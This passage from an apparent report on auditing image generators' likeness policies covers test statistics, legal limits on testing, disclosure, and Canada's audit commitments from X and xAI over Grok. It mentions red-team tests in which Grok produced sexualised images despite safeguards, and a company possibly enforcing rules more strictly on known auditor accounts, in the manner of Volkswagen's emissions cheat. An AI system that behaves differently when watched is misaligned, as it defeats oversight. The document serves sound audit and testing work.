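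To audit a policy on dead people's likenesses, the auditor could compare how the model responds to requests for two actors who died in the same year and were about equally famous, one with a company managing her image and the other with no known estate. If the policy protects likenesses for a fixed number of years, the model should treat both alike. If the policy lets estates opt out, the responses may differ because one estate may have objected. The difference would still be worth publishing, since it shows how much protection depends on having a representative.

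A family that agrees to help could file a genuine objection so that the auditor can time the company's response. If the family and the company's management agree, an unrelated person could then file a false objection to see whether the company checks who is asking.

### How much a clean result proves

A model that refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1%. If that rate is *p*, the chance of refusing all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1%. In general, by the same 5% threshold, a model that refuses all *n* requests could have a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

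| Forbidden requests tested, with no failures | Failure rate the test can't rule out | Failures per million forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model that passed the 300-prompt test could still fail 10,000 times a day if it received a million forbidden requests daily. Large services operate on roughly this scale. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images from one account over nine days, or about 490,000 a day. Most services receive far fewer forbidden requests than ordinary ones, but a fixed list of test prompts doesn't reflect how hard users try to get forbidden pictures.

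Small samples make it equally hard to show that a company has improved. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in which Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts and then 29 of 43. Dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error gives

z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 1.6

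where 0.755 is the rate for both rounds combined. By convention, researchers look for a z value of at least 1.96, which chance alone would produce in either direction about 5% of the time. So chance could explain the fall. X and xAI didn't answer questions about what they had changed between the rounds, according to the Irish Examiner. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round.

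Paired tests get more information from the same number of requests. Imagine 400 pairs of matched photos, one of a man and one of a woman. The model allows both pictures in 330 pairs and refuses both in 40. It refuses only the woman's in 22 pairs and only the man's in 8. The pairs with matching answers reveal nothing about unequal treatment, so the auditor compares the other 30:

z = (22 − 8) / √(22 + 8) ≈ 2.6

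This is good evidence of a difference. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared the overall refusal rates of 15.5% and 12%, z would be only about 1.4. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should also expect, on average, one significant result even if the model treats everyone alike.

An average refusal rate can hide a problem with one phrase or group. The system in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* wrongly refused only 1.2% of ordinary requests, but nearly all of those requests used one of 18 phrases, "the bald person". It must have refused that phrase for roughly one photo in five. An auditor should publish results for each phrase and each group, so that the people affected can find out.

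### What testers may lawfully do

Many tests can avoid using real people. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) tested commercial image editors for previewing cosmetic surgery, using only computer-generated faces. It ran every planned combination and reported where its measuring software failed, so readers could see that it hadn't discarded inconvenient results. But it didn't record the demographic make-up of the faces, which a fairness audit would have to do.

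Auditors can't use invented faces to test fame or consent records, because an invented person has neither. They can test consent records with adult volunteers, provided the volunteers know what the auditor will request and who will see the results. The law may still limit what the auditor can request. Reuters' reporters didn't request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the Irish Examiner notes could have fallen under laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

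Generating sexual images of children is illegal even when the purpose is to test a model's safeguards, and if the safeguards fail, the test creates the material that the auditor wants to prevent. Mai and colleagues explain that Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorise organisations to test whether a system produces such images. The defence also covers intimate images of adults, but it isn't in operation yet. The US has no comparable exemption, so outside auditors there can't lawfully check one of the most important rules.

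Auditors can test with stand-ins, such as consenting adults in place of abuse victims, or adult nudity in place of sexual images of children. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real abuse, because models may represent the two kinds of content differently. To test a downloadable add-on without generating a picture, researchers can load it into a model, feed random noise through, and look for a telltale pattern in the model's internal activity. So far this method can detect a category of abuse but not whether an add-on targets Dana, and outsiders can't use it on a hosted service.

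Auditors also have to decide whom to tell about a failure. A security researcher who finds a software flaw usually warns the vendor and publishes after a fix. Mai and colleagues observe that no central body coordinates such reports for generative AI, and that some vendors profit from the flaw. They cite an audit in which Alaa Daffalla, Sarah Chao and Eric Zeng asked 155 face-swap services to put faces on nude images, and about 70% complied. Privately warning the services that complied might only help them hide.

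Even reputable companies can make testing difficult by suspending accounts that send forbidden requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith. Auditors should still use some ordinary, unannounced accounts, because a company could enforce its policy more strictly on accounts it knows belong to auditors. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

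### What only the company can see

Even well-designed tests can't measure how often real users get forbidden pictures. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that other people can see images from Grok's app and website only if the user shares a link. Researchers could count the Grok account's public posts, but they couldn't sample those private pictures.

Registry errors are mostly hidden too. Volunteers can find mistakes in their own records, but they can't learn how often the system confuses two strangers outside the test. An auditor can file a complaint and time the reply, but can't tell whether the company answers everyone that quickly or how many valid complaints it rejects. Testers in several countries can compare the answers they get. But without company records, they may not know whether a difference comes from the law, a gradual launch or a poorly translated filter.

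Companies should give auditors a random sample of real requests and decisions, with users' identities removed, as well as logs of consent changes and complaints. The sample should include refusals, which leave no picture for anyone to report. Each record should also include the version of the model and filters in use, so auditors can tell whether an improvement followed a particular change.

The company's own summary isn't enough for an audit. In March 2026, X told the Commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. X's description would fit a fall from 2 million images to 1 million or from 200 to 100.

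### The audits promised in Canada

Canada is the best current test of whether a regulator can get better information. X and xAI promised the Commissioner an annual audit by a qualified independent third party. The audit must cover the safeguards on the Grok account, the chatbot inside X, and Grok's separate app and website, and include statistics on how well those safeguards work. The companies also promised quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, on their safeguards, removal of harmful content and handling of complaints. These commitments last until the problem of sexualised deepfakes is "fully resolved", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

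As of early December 2026, neither the companies nor the Commissioner appears to have published any of the reports or audits. The companies agreed to send these documents to the regulator, not the public, so the lack of publication doesn't mean they have broken their promise. If the quarters run from the Commissioner's findings on June 11, the first report was due in September and the second is due within days. The first annual audit might not be due until June 2027.

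The Commissioner also can't issue orders or fines, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, so the audits depend on the companies' cooperation. The companies have already declined his recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator.

The audit's terms concern sexualised deepfakes, so the auditor needn't examine political fakes or videos of the dead. They also don't require a count of wrongful refusals, so xAI could improve its statistics by refusing every photo of a woman. Publishing the test methods and error rates, without the prompts that got past the safeguards, would let outsiders check for this.

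### Which policies are easiest to check

A gender rule is probably the easiest to check from outside, because auditors can change one feature of a photo, know what answer the policy requires and don't need company records. A ban on depicting famous people is almost as easy to check if the operator publishes the list of names. If the ban refers only to "recognisable" people, auditors have to guess whom it covers.

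An opt-in policy takes more work to audit because the auditor has to recruit volunteers and follow them for weeks. But the volunteers know exactly what they agreed to, so the results are hard to dispute. An opt-out policy is harder to audit because a refusal to draw an actor could be an error or a response to an objection that nobody outside the company knows about. A policy for the dead has the same problem if it depends on objections from estates. Outsiders can check an age rule fairly well for adults, but for now they can hardly check it for children, whom it is meant to protect.

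Use-based rules are the hardest to check because reasonable people disagree about which uses are acceptable. A company can defend almost any single refusal as a matter of judgement, so auditors need large, balanced samples to show that its judgement favours one party.

A ban on depicting any real person would be the easiest policy to audit, because one recognisable picture of the prime minister would prove a violation. A rule based on gender is similarly easy to check. Both are easy to audit because they ignore what the people involved want. The ban would stop a grandson from animating his grandmother's photo, and the gender rule would refuse a female athlete a picture that it allows her male teammate.

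Still, a protection that nobody can verify isn't much use to Dana. Operators can make use-based rules easier to check by basing parts of them on what a picture visibly shows. For example, two people can usually agree on whether an edited photo shows more of a colleague's body than the original did, even if they may never agree on whether a joke about a minister is fair.
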